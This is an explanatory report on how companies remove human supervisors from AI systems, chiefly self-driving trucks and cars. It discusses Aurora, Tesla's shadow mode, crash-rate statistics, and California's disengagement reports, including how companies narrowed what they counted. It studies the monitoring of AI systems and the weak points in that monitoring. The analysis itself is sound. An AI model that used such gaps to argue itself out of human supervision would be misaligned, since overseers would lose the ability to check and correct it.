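# What companies should report publicly when they remove human supervisors from AI systems

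## How human supervision is removed in stages

Companies that build AI systems to drive trucks, renew prescriptions or write software usually begin with a human supervisor who approves, watches, corrects or later reviews what the system does. Under staged autonomy, a company reduces this supervision in steps, offers the results of each step as its reason for taking the next, and may eventually remove the supervisor. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) sets out a strict version for medical software, in which a system gets no authority in advance and even extensive evidence earns it only a limited role under continued supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of actions for a user. It says developers should relax approval requirements based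 on performance data, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a company is justified in moving to the next stage of removing supervision, because the company usually runs the system, keeps the records and makes the decision.

### Where a supervisor can stand

A supervisor can approve each action before it happens, watch and be ready to take over, help remotely when asked, or review a sample of the work afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each role gives the supervisor different information and a different workload.

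Supervision is tightest when a person must approve an AI system's actions beforehand, an arrangement specialists call having a human "in the loop". Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, starts this way. A physician reviews the renewals of the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefit manager. Many AI agents also stop to ask their users for permission, which blurs the line between user and overseer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates prior approval the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that approvers begin to rubber-stamp decisions as the volume grows. Approvers can also check only what they see, so a user who approves an agent's plan will not catch a wrong detail in one of the steps.

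A person who watches a system and can take over is "on the loop". One example is the test driver of a self-driving car in California. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains its new rules, the driver must monitor the surroundings, the response of the steering and brakes, and the behaviour of the driving software, and must be able to take over at once. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux to distinguish watching from approval, where nothing happens until the person acts. A watched system carries on unless the person acts, so a watcher who stops paying attention always lets the work through, whereas an inattentive approver may either hold it up or approve it without checking.

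Remote assistance moves the person out of the vehicle, usually to advise it rather than steer it. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked several self-driving companies how they use remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes specialists who answer requests from the company's trucks. A truck acts on their suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo said in its reply that its agents do not watch vehicles for signs of trouble. If the software fails to recognize that a situation is ambiguous, therefore, no human gets involved unless a rider calls for help, as Tesla's cars allow.

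In the last position, the supervisor reviews finished work. Under Doctronic's plan, clinicians review every prescription renewal this way for the next 1,000 patients. At larger volumes, a company can review a sample. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* studied tutors who read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. It predicts that such work will spread because the time lag lets people keep up with more autonomous systems. But a reviewer may not find a bad renewal until after the patient has taken the drug.

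### Aurora's trucks, 2025 to 2026

Aurora Innovation, an American developer of self-driving heavy trucks, has publicly gone through most of these arrangements. It first ran supervised pilot hauls with a person at the wheel for more than four years, according to The Robot Report's *Aurora begins driverless commercial trucking in Texas* (2025). In spring 2025 it took the human operator out of the driver's seat on the highway between Dallas and Houston. Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that the company based this decision on years of supervised testing, more than 1,200 driverless miles and a completed safety case, a formal argument that the trucks were safe enough. On some trips an observer rode in the back.

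Less than three weeks later a person was in the front seat again. Urmson (2025), Aurora's chief executive, wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, had asked for this because of prototype parts in its vehicle. He wrote that safety did not require an observer, citing 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements, and that the observer would not operate the truck. *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. But an Aurora spokesperson quoted in Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026) said observers "could be in any seat" because they do not interact with the truck in driverless mode. These accounts put the truck at different stages of removing supervision. If the observer could brake,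 Aurora had gone back to a supervisor who watches and can take over, but an outsider would need to see the observer's written instructions to know whether it had.

By January 2026, Aurora claimed 250,000 driverless miles and no collisions attributed to its system, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*. In July it launched a new fleet, on trucks from another manufacturer, with nobody in the front seats. Lockridge reports that Aurora cited nearly 440,000 driverless miles and a review by an outside firm, Edge Case, which Aurora says found the safety case "well-structured". An employee may still ride in the rear to help with breakdowns, but Aurora says this person does not supervise the driving. The remaining human supervision is remote. Specialists in Texas and Pennsylvania answer requests from the trucks, and the company later reviews recordings of those sessions.

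The mileage total includes months when Aurora had an observer in the front seat, so readers cannot tell from it how far the trucks have driven with that seat empty.

### The terms

An *intervention* is any act by which a human supervisor stops, corrects or takes over from the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes supervision as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, in which the supervisor may also decide to do nothing. A low count of interventions can therefore reflect a capable system or an inattentive supervisor. Yet companies often treat a lack of interventions as proof that they can do without the supervisor. The self-driving truck company Kodiak says its trucks complete the Dallas–Houston run without the safety observer taking control, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports that Kodiak plans to remove the observer by the end of 2026. California published counts of disengagements,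 one kind of intervention, until it dropped the requirement in 2026.

In *shadow mode*, software runs on real inputs and records what it would have done while a human, or an older system, keeps control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after tests on stored data and in simulation, and before a small live release. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) turns it into a gate. For each task the software makes a decision and so does a human who cannot see the software's answer. Every disagreement marks the task as one that needs a human, and the score is

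α = (all tasks − tasks that need a human) / all tasks.

If the software and its human supervisor disagree on 60 of 1,000 tasks, their agreement rate, α, is 0.94. The software goes live if the company's target is 0.94 or lower, but goes back for more engineering if the target is 0.95. Agreement does not show that either the software or the supervisor was right.

*Exposure* is the number of miles, hours, cases or actions over which someone counts events, and it is the denominator of any event rate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a count without exposure reflects both how the system behaves and how much it is used. Exposure matters even when the count is zero. By a standard rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with zero events, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the exposure, so a system with no collisions in 250,000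 miles could still have a true rate of one in about 83,000 miles. Because severe crashes are rare, Lin and colleagues say that demonstrating a difference in safety would take hundreds of millions of miles.

*Operating conditions* are the places, tasks, speeds, weather or types of case in which a company allows its system to work. In driving, the technical term is "operational design domain". Aurora started with one highway and later added night driving and routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo. Miles driven on the first highway are, on their own, weak evidence of how the system performs under the other conditions, which is why Lin and colleagues treat the conditions as part of the claim.

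A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has no fixed form. The California DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, and asks manufacturers to explain which standards and methods they applied. It also asks for a comprehensive description of the case, including how the evidence supports it, but does not require the company to hand over all the evidence. So when a company says it has completed its safety case, it is reporting that it has satisfied itself, and outsiders need to be able to read the case to check that judgment.

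A *checkable claim* is one that a company publishes with enough definitions, counts, exposure data and access for an outsider to find it false. Lin and colleagues propose a similar standard for comparing systems, which they call an "evaluation contract". Under it, the evaluator must state what capability the figures represent, the exposure and conditions they cover, how the events entered the data, and who may see them. Aurora's record of no collisions attributed to its system is not yet checkable. To test it, an outsider would want a list of every collision, Aurora's rule for assigning blame, the miles driven on each route with and without a person in the front seat, and an independent record to compare with the list. Crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, help identify collisions, but they don't include mileage and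 may be incomplete or unverified.

### Why the developer holds the full record

A crash leaves traces with the police, the insurers and the other driver, but when a supervisor prevents one, the only trace may be in the vehicle's log. In shadow mode, the software makes decisions without controlling the vehicle, so even a passenger would not notice them.

The operator therefore has both the best evidence and the most at stake in what it shows. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence. The operator has the logs, the mileage and the context of each failure, but may also choose the event categories and the baseline for comparison. They do not dismiss companies' own analyses, which in many cases nobody else could produce, but they ask for open methods and, where feasible, replication by someone else.

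Markey asked developers how often their vehicles call for remote help and how often the answer changes the vehicle's plan. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies". Waymo said it tracks requests by city and time of day and that the rate per mile has fallen, but it did not give the rate. Motional, another developer, reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Without totals, these percentages don't show that self-driving vehicles in general need less help, or even that Motional's do. If Motional's total interactions had grown more than fifteenfold, the number involving these obstacles would have risen.

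Companies may also delete some of the evidence before an auditor arrives. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that it does not keep the raw data streamed to its remote agents after a session ends, and that it permanently deletes logs once their retention period is over.

### Three views on what companies should disclose

Some people want every company to publish the same figures at the same intervals. In the United States, the main proposal for this is the AV Safety Data Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July 2025 and Senator Markey introduced in the Senate in January 2026. *AV Safety Data Act*, a summary from Markey's office, calls the existing data "woefully incomplete". The bill would require companies to report monthly on miles driven, on crashes, injuries and deaths, and on sudden braking, which the bill's backers regard as a sign that a vehicle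 has met something it cannot handle. Regulators could then act before such behaviour leads to an injury. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act*, from Mullin's office, adds that consistent reports would let people compare manufacturers with one another and with human drivers. According to a summary on congress.wiki, NHTSA would publish the data in machine-readable form, with mileage broken down by software version, road type and location. The bill's supporters include Consumer Reports and the Transport Workers Union.

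Others would give detailed data to a regulator or auditor in confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for this at the leading AI companies, because checking a company's safety claims takes deep access to its systems and to non-public documents such as incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. Secure channels and legal safeguards would protect the company's secrets, as they do in other sectors with strict confidentiality. The self-driving companies put more weight on protecting their secrets. Interiano offered Markey's staff a private briefing, and Tesla proposed to talk through "the appropriate channels". May Mobility declared its remote-assistance rates confidential business information, the usual label for material that a company gives a regulator and asks it to withhold from the public. It argued that competitors could use the figures to do it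 substantial harm.

The third position is that companies should report harmful outcomes and keep their development data private. Its supporters argue that the public's concern is whether people get hurt, and that development figures mislead. May Mobility told Markey that rates of remote help change quickly, follow no common standard and "aren't comparable". Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is immaterial to how well its system drives, and pointed to its record on serious crashes. California accepted a milder form of the argument. According to the California DMV, stakeholders urged the state to stop collecting every routine or precautionary takeover and to count only those that follow a malfunction affecting the driving task. The department agreed that the old reports had given no meaningful safety insight, and said that the new ones would capture actual performance problems instead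 of "conservative safety practices".

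## What shadow-mode data can and cannot show

Tesla made the best-known attempt to use shadow-mode data to justify removing a driver. In October 2016 the company announced that all its new cars would carry the hardware for full self-driving. The software would at first run in the background, recording when it would have avoided or caused an accident. According to *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to persuade regulators with enough of this data to show statistically that the software prevents crashes. Tesla would "allow it to take action" only after that.

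### Tesla's record in California

California required companies with a testing permit to report each year how far their cars had driven autonomously and how often a failure or safety concern had ended the autonomous driving, which is called a disengagement. Tesla never reported much. For 2015 it listed no disengagements. For 2016 it listed 182 in 550 miles, nearly all of them in four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. BloombergNEF noted that industry analysts already considered the reports an imperfect measure because most companies also tested outside California.

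In its letter to California for 2017, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla wrote that it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads and so had no disengagements to report. It added that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing autonomous features in shadow mode, which let it draw on "billions of miles of real-world driving data". Tesla compared the results with Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system, and with what drivers did.

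The letter for 2019 was similar. One car had made a single 12.2-mile demonstration run around Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, without a disengagement, and Tesla again cited billions of miles from customers. These were the first autonomous miles the company had reported in California since 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*. State records show none from 2020 through 2025 and 562 miles in total since 2016, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles in the state between 2014 and 2023.

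The state's rules allowed Tesla to leave its customers' miles out of its reports. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the reports exclude driving in other states, simulation, and systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. A human driver must supervise those systems at all times. Tesla wrote that its customers' cars were not autonomous vehicles under California law. It therefore had no autonomous driving to account for when the state asked about failures, yet it cited more experience than any competitor when it described its progress. Both statements can be true, because "billions of miles" measures how far the customers drove. Using that figure to judge how well the software would drive requires several steps of inference.

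### From a log to a safety claim

Suppose a customer's car comes up behind a parked van. The driver steers around it, but the software running in the background would have stopped. To base a safety claim on this moment, the developer has to record what the software would have done, compare it with what the driver did, decide which action was right if they differ, and predict how the software would perform with nobody at the wheel.

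A fleet produces more data than anyone can upload, so the developer writes rules for what to keep. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes some typical triggers: two cameras disagree about an object, an object flickers in and out between frames, the light changes sharply at the mouth of a tunnel, or there is an obstacle ahead and no attempt to avoid it. These rules help engineers find faults to fix, but they also determine which faults can be recorded. If every camera misses a pedestrian, for example, the cameras don't disagree, and the first trigger doesn't fire. In 2016 Teslarati reported that Tesla's cars would log only cases where Autopilot would have acted. Under that rule, if the software ignored a child and the driver braked, the car would log nothing.

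Tesla later described a fuller comparison, but it still uploads only selected data. In its letter for 2019, it mentioned collecting data on "targeted roadways". An outsider can't calculate an error rate by dividing the faults in such data by the fleet's total mileage.

Comparing the software with the driver can also mislead, because most driving is uneventful and software can match a human nearly all the time without being able to drive. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a small neural network that received only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other vehicles or pedestrians. It still predicted the human driver's path over the next eight seconds better than the far more elaborate planners they tested.

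The driver and the software can also agree when both are wrong. If the driver rolls through a stop sign and the software would have done the same, the log shows a match. The second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores driving software on recorded scenes, does not penalize software for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

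Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. Stopping behind the van and steering around it may both be fine, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists penalizing valid alternatives as one reason scores on recorded data mislead. Distance from the driver's path is also a poor measure of danger. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) points out that a merge to the left and a merge to the right can earn the same score even if one of them would hit a car in the next lane. Somebody therefore has to judge the disagreements, and that person usually works for the developer. Even an honest judge may not be able to decide from the log, because it records only what followed from the driver's choice. If the software would have braked but the driver did not, and nothing happened, the software may have raised a false alarm or the driver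 may have been lucky.

The last step, predicting how the software would do alone, is the hardest because the software doesn't control the car in shadow mode. Even after it makes a mistake, its next decision starts from a position that a competent human chose. If the software were in control, a small steering error would leave the car slightly off its line, the next decision would start from there, and the errors could add up until the car reached a position that human drivers rarely get into. Other road users would react to the car's movements, too. Engineers call shadow mode an "open-loop", or offline, test because the software's choices don't affect what happens next, as they would in a "closed-loop" test. Running shadow mode in more cars doesn't change this.

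### How well offline scores predict driving

Several groups have measured the gap by comparing the same software's output with an expert's recorded driving, then letting it drive in a simulator and counting completed trips, as well as collisions and other failures.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images and sent each on 25 trips at a time through a simulated town it had not seen in training. Among the half with the best offline scores, steering error was only weakly related to success, with a correlation of 0.39 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Three models had nearly the same average steering error in the new town but completed 4%, 36% and 56% of their trips. In another pair with similar accuracy, one model drove well and the other crashed every time, typically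 because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, which are brief errors that barely change an average over hours of driving.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras angled to the left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course. A developer could therefore make shadow-mode data more informative by also testing the software on views from positions the driver never took.

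Dauner and colleagues found that the two kinds of score can rank planners in opposite order. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, to test planners on 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each, and scored them out of 100. Their small network, which had no information about other cars, got 86 for predicting the human but only 50 to 54 for driving. A planner based on hand-written rules got 42 for predicting the human and 92 to 93 for driving. In one scene, a simpler rule-based planner took a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, while the network took the human's lane, built up small errors and ran off the road.

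The researchers also found a way to do well on both tests. They kept the rule-based planner and let a neural network adjust only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller never used. The offline score doubled to 84, but the simulated car drove exactly as before.

Closed-loop scores have their own biases. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the simulated traffic follows much the same rules as a simple rule-based planner, which may inflate such planners' scores. But this bias does not explain the result here, because the rule-based planner did just as well when the other cars replayed their recorded paths.

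Later experiments have used harder routes and better offline scores. Aich and colleagues tested 82 models on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They included the two offline measures that had worked best in Codevilla and colleagues' tests with a single forward camera, where the correlations were 0.65 and 0.64. In the new tests, those measures had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score that also counts collisions and traffic violations. Aich and colleagues' own measure, which gives more weight to moments when the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. When they repeated the test with a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, a simpler measure predicted the driving score better than theirs.

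Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners that had taken both kinds of test. Across seven planners, distance from the human's path did not predict driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the scores they print give about −0.14, and with so few planners neither figure is distinguishable from zero. NAVSIM's combined score, which covers collisions, staying on the road and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with driving score across eight planners. The correlation for the collision component alone was only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. This is a problem for safety claims, because collisions matter most to them and are where the offline test is least able to distinguish planners.

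Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports a more favourable result. The team trained a single design at many sizes and found that offline error and simulated failures fell together as they used more computing power for training. They argue that earlier studies found a weak link between the two because those studies compared planners with different designs and training methods. This is a fair point in favour of shadow mode, since a developer that compares this month's version with last month's may be right to read a falling error as progress.

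This result has two limits. The team counted a simulated trip as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so their closed-loop score partly measures resemblance to a human. An improving trend also doesn't show how often the car fails in absolute terms, and failures can halve and still be too frequent for the car to drive alone.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation and research software. Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak correlation to hold on real roads, though not necessarily with the same figures. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends backing any claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. Shadow mode can supply only the test on real recordings.

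### Where shadow mode is useful

Shadow mode can test software over many miles without adding danger, because the software controls nothing. By 2019 Tesla was collecting data from 425,000 customers' cars and said it could shadow-test many millions of miles a day, according to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car*. At that rate, its fleet would pass Waymo's nine-year total of test miles in California within days.

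Fleet size matters most for recording rare events. Aich and colleagues note that driving datasets contain almost no near-collisions or pedestrians stepping out abruptly, and a test fleet of a few hundred cars may drive for a long time before encountering such an event. Several hundred thousand cars with well-chosen triggers will record many. Engineers can then rebuild these scenes in a simulator and let the software drive through them, which turns open-loop data into closed-loop tests.

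Some questions can also be answered without predicting what would have happened next. Whether a cyclist was in the road doesn't depend on who was driving, so a developer whose software has a separate perception module can test that module on recorded data. Much the same may hold for software that answers one question at a time, such as the diagnostic tools that hospitals put through silent trials, because each answer has less influence on the next input.

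Shadow mode can also show that software is not ready. If the software would have run many red lights, the company has good reason to keep a human driver. A log with no such errors is a much weaker reason to remove the driver, because it may reflect what the developer chose to log, how it judged disagreements between the software and the driver, or the driver's habit of avoiding dangerous situations.

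Axios quoted David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, who wanted data proving a safety benefit before companies used people "as human guinea pigs". Several experts told the outlet that an independent third party should assess each company's claims. To assess shadow-mode claims, that party would need the logging rules, the total miles the software ran, the number of disagreements, and a random sample of those disagreements to judge for itself. The sample matters most because it would show how often the developer's own judges had excused the software's mistakes.

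### How many miles without a crash are enough

Once software controls a vehicle, its miles can count directly as evidence about crashes. If the chance of a crash is p on every mile, and each mile is independent of the others, then the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound already used for Aurora's trucks:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" here means a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, since that probability would also depend on prior knowledge of the system.

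By this rule, Tesla's 12.2-mile run without a disengagement in 2019 is compatible with a rate of one every four miles, close to the one every three miles its cars had in 2016. In July 2026 Tesla cited more than 380,000 robotaxi miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" had a clear definition, the true rate could be as high as one incident in about 127,000 miles. In December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included supervised driving, so nobody outside Tesla knows what n to use.

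The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same reasoning in a widely cited 2016 estimate of the mileage needed to compare death rates. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7 and the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

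Only miles on which the software could have caused a crash count toward n. In shadow mode it could not have caused one, so n includes none of the billions of miles Tesla's customers drove, even though that total looks more than sufficient.

The rule also assumes that the crash rate stays constant. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but companies keep updating their software and moving to new roads, and a major change can alter the rate. Miles driven before the change are then weaker evidence of the current system's crash rate.

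Zhao and colleagues offer a way to combine road tests with other evidence. An assessor can start with a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with both that belief and the road tests. The researchers suggest basing the belief on simulation, formal checks of simple safety subsystems, and the past performance of similar systems. Shadow-mode results could reasonably be included too. They would help a company justify starting road tests and might reduce the number of miles it then needs, but only to the extent that the assessor can check them.

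### What a supervised record hides

When the software drives and a human supervisor watches, the crashes are real, but they are only the ones that the supervisor failed to prevent. The catch rate is the share of the system's harmful errors that the supervisor stops in time. If every crash in the record began with an error by the software, then

crash rate without supervisor = crash rate with supervisor ÷ (1 − catch rate)

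A system might crash once per million miles under supervision. If its supervisors catch 95% of the errors that would otherwise end in a crash, the recorded crashes come from the remaining 5%, and the software alone would crash once every 50,000 miles. If they catch 80%, it would crash once every 200,000 miles.

| Catch rate | Crashes prevented for each one that happened | Miles per crash without the supervisor |
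|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 500,000 |
| 80% | 4 | 200,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 10,000 |

A given crash record implies worse software if the supervisors were better at preventing crashes. A company therefore undermines its case for removing safety drivers when it cites their low crash rate and also praises their training.

The more errors supervisors catch, the more miles a company also needs. If supervisors catch 95% of errors, only a twentieth of the software's otherwise fatal errors cause deaths, so RAND's 275 million miles without a death become 5.5 billion supervised miles. In shadow mode, the human does all the driving, so the software's errors can't cause crashes and the crash record provides no evidence of the software's quality.

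The formula is a simplification. Some crashes in a supervised car are the fault of another driver or the supervisor, and removing the supervisor would not make those more frequent. The formula also uses a single catch rate, although some errors are harder to catch than others. A person may have several seconds to correct a car that drifts slowly out of its lane, but almost none if it swerves. If the errors that remain as the software improves are mostly sudden, the overall catch rate will fall even if the supervisors are just as alert.

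To estimate its supervisors' catch rate, a company needs to know how many crashes they prevented and how many they missed. It can count interventions, but supervisors often take over as a precaution, so most interventions may not have prevented a crash. Engineers usually address this with counterfactual replay, in which they simulate what would have happened if the supervisor had not intervened. The result depends on how the simulated software and traffic behave in the seconds after the takeover, and nobody observed what the real software and traffic would have done without it. A company that assumes other drivers would have braked in time will find that its supervisors prevented few crashes, and may then conclude that it can remove them.

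## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2025

A company can count its supervisors' interventions even if it cannot tell how many prevented a crash. From 2014 to April 2026, California's disengagement reports gave the public a version of that count for every company with a testing permit.

The idea came partly from the federal government. According to a later California DMV rulemaking, NHTSA suggested in 2013 that states ask for data on crashes during testing and on occasions when a car prompted its driver to take over because the system had failed or could not handle the situation. California also asked about takeovers that drivers initiated. This made the reports more useful, because a supervisor matters most when the car doesn't detect its own error, but it also made them depend on the judgment of the drivers and their employers.

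### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car without a driver, a deactivation counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

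The words "failure" and "required" gave companies a lot of discretion over which disengagements to report. A driver who takes over because a cyclist is wobbling may have prevented a crash or been overcautious, and the rule did not specify who should decide or how. The California DMV also described the rule in incompatible ways. When it adopted the definition, it wanted to keep manufacturers from "reporting each common or routine disengagement", according to a passage quoted in a filing by Waymo (2016). But in its 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons*, it wrote that the old rule had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

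Each entry described one disengagement. The company stated what kind of road the car was on, whether it had a driver at the time, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended the autonomous driving. It also had to explain the cause in language a non-technical reader could follow, including any part played by weather, traffic or construction. Separately, the company listed each test car's autonomous miles by month. A form from the California DMV (2020) also has a column for each car's total disengagements for the year.

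The rule did not require companies to report the software version or the miles driven on each type of road. An outsider could therefore see that a disengagement had happened on a highway, but could not calculate the disengagement rate on highways.

In March 2017 the state proposed that companies also describe the type of incident that each takeover had averted. Apple (2017) objected that this "requires speculation about future events that have not occurred", and the department withdrew the proposal in October on the same ground (California DMV, *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, 2017). In the same revision it introduced a common form, stopped asking about planned tests, and stopped collecting the time that drivers took to respond to a car's warning. It reasoned that this time might be hard to measure when the driver had acted first. Waymo had measured it for many of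 its 2016 warnings, with an average of 0.90 seconds. Response times were among the few public facts about how well the supervisors did their job, and the state could have kept asking for them when the car gave a warning.

The reports left out simulation, driving in other states and the driver assistance in Tesla's customers' cars. They also left out driving on private roads and vehicles under a deployment permit, as the California DMV noted when it released the last of the reports. A company needs that permit before it can offer its cars for public use, so its cars dropped out of the reports as it moved from testing to regular service.

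New companies also did not have to file their first report until after November of the year following their permit, so a company that received one in January 2018 did not have to report until January 2020. By February 2019, 62 companies held permits to test with a driver, but only 48 had filed reports for 2018, according to a California DMV release (2019).

### The published figures

In the first round of reports, which ran to November 2015, seven companies reported 2,704 disengagements, according to an article on the website of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. Google's cars drove 424,331 of the roughly 460,000 total miles and had 341 disengagements, or one every 1,244 miles. Mercedes-Benz reported 967 disengagements in 1,337 miles, or one every 1.4 miles.

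By 2018 the yearly total had grown to 2.05 million miles. *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* (Bigelow, 2019) lists 114 disengagements for Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, and 86 for Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. Apple, filing for the first time, had 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which AppleInsider noted could make its system the worst being tested in the state. Claims Journal published the rates for 2019.

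| Year to November | Google / Waymo: miles per disengagement | Cruise | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | no report due | no permit |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,236 | no report due |
| 2018 | 11,018 | 5,205 | 1.15 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 118 |

By these figures, Waymo improved about tenfold in four years, Cruise about tenfold in two, and Apple a hundredfold in one. The last report, for the year to November 2025, covered more than 9 million test miles. The department repeated in its announcement that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

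### What Google and Apple counted

Google sorted its first 341 disengagements into 272 in which the technology had failed and 69 in which the driver had taken over for safety. It said the driver had prevented the car from touching another object in only 13 of the 69. Waymo's filing for 2016 repeats the first year's total and mileage. It gives rates of 0.64 and 0.16 per 1,000 miles for the two groups, which match the counts of 272 and 69.

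The published events were a small selection, however. Waymo reported 124 disengagements for 2016, but according to its filing, its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Waymo counted a handover by the software as a failure only if the fault might affect safe operation. When a driver took over, the system flagged the event, and engineers could replay it to see what would have happened without the takeover and decide whether it mattered for safety.

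Waymo did not publish how many takeovers it had judged insignificant, or how it expected other road users to behave in the simulator. Outsiders can check that its 124 entries add up, but not whether it was right to leave out the other takeovers. They also cannot verify Google's figure of 13 averted contacts, because it depends on predictions of what would have happened without the takeovers.

The filing also shows how an overall rate can obscure differences between types of disengagement. Waymo reported that its overall rate had fallen by 75% in a year, from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. The rate for failures that the car had detected itself, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, fell by 89%. The rate for safety takeovers by drivers fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13. There were 69 safety takeovers in the first period and about 80 in the second, over about 50% more miles, and with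 so few events the drop in the rate could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in faults that the car could already detect. The figures gave little evidence that drivers had to take over for safety less often, which a company would need to show before removing them.

Apple changed how it counted disengagements partway through its first report. From April 2017 to June 2018 it counted all of them. Drivers initiated 40,198 and the software initiated 36,359 in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile in total. Apple had told its drivers to take control in any situation beyond the system's proven abilities, such as a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle. From July 2018 it reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It had 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

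Apple's reported rate thus improved more than 6,000-fold when it changed the definition. The company was open about this, and its letter to the state, quoted by AppleInsider, called the earlier counts "over-inclusive". But the rate of one every 1.15 miles mixes the two methods and describes neither. (Over the whole period from April 2017 the figure is 1.05, so the better-known one probably covers only the last twelve months.)

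The new test closely resembled one that Apple had asked California to adopt in its letter of April 2017. Apple proposed counting only unexpected events in which the driver had to take control to prevent a crash or traffic violation. Companies would leave out software faults that did not affect safety, takeovers at the driver's discretion, and takeovers in places where drivers had orders to take control. The state kept its own definition, but Apple began applying a narrower one anyway about a year later. To apply it, Apple had to judge what might have happened without the driver, although it had told the state that companies should not have to report such speculation.

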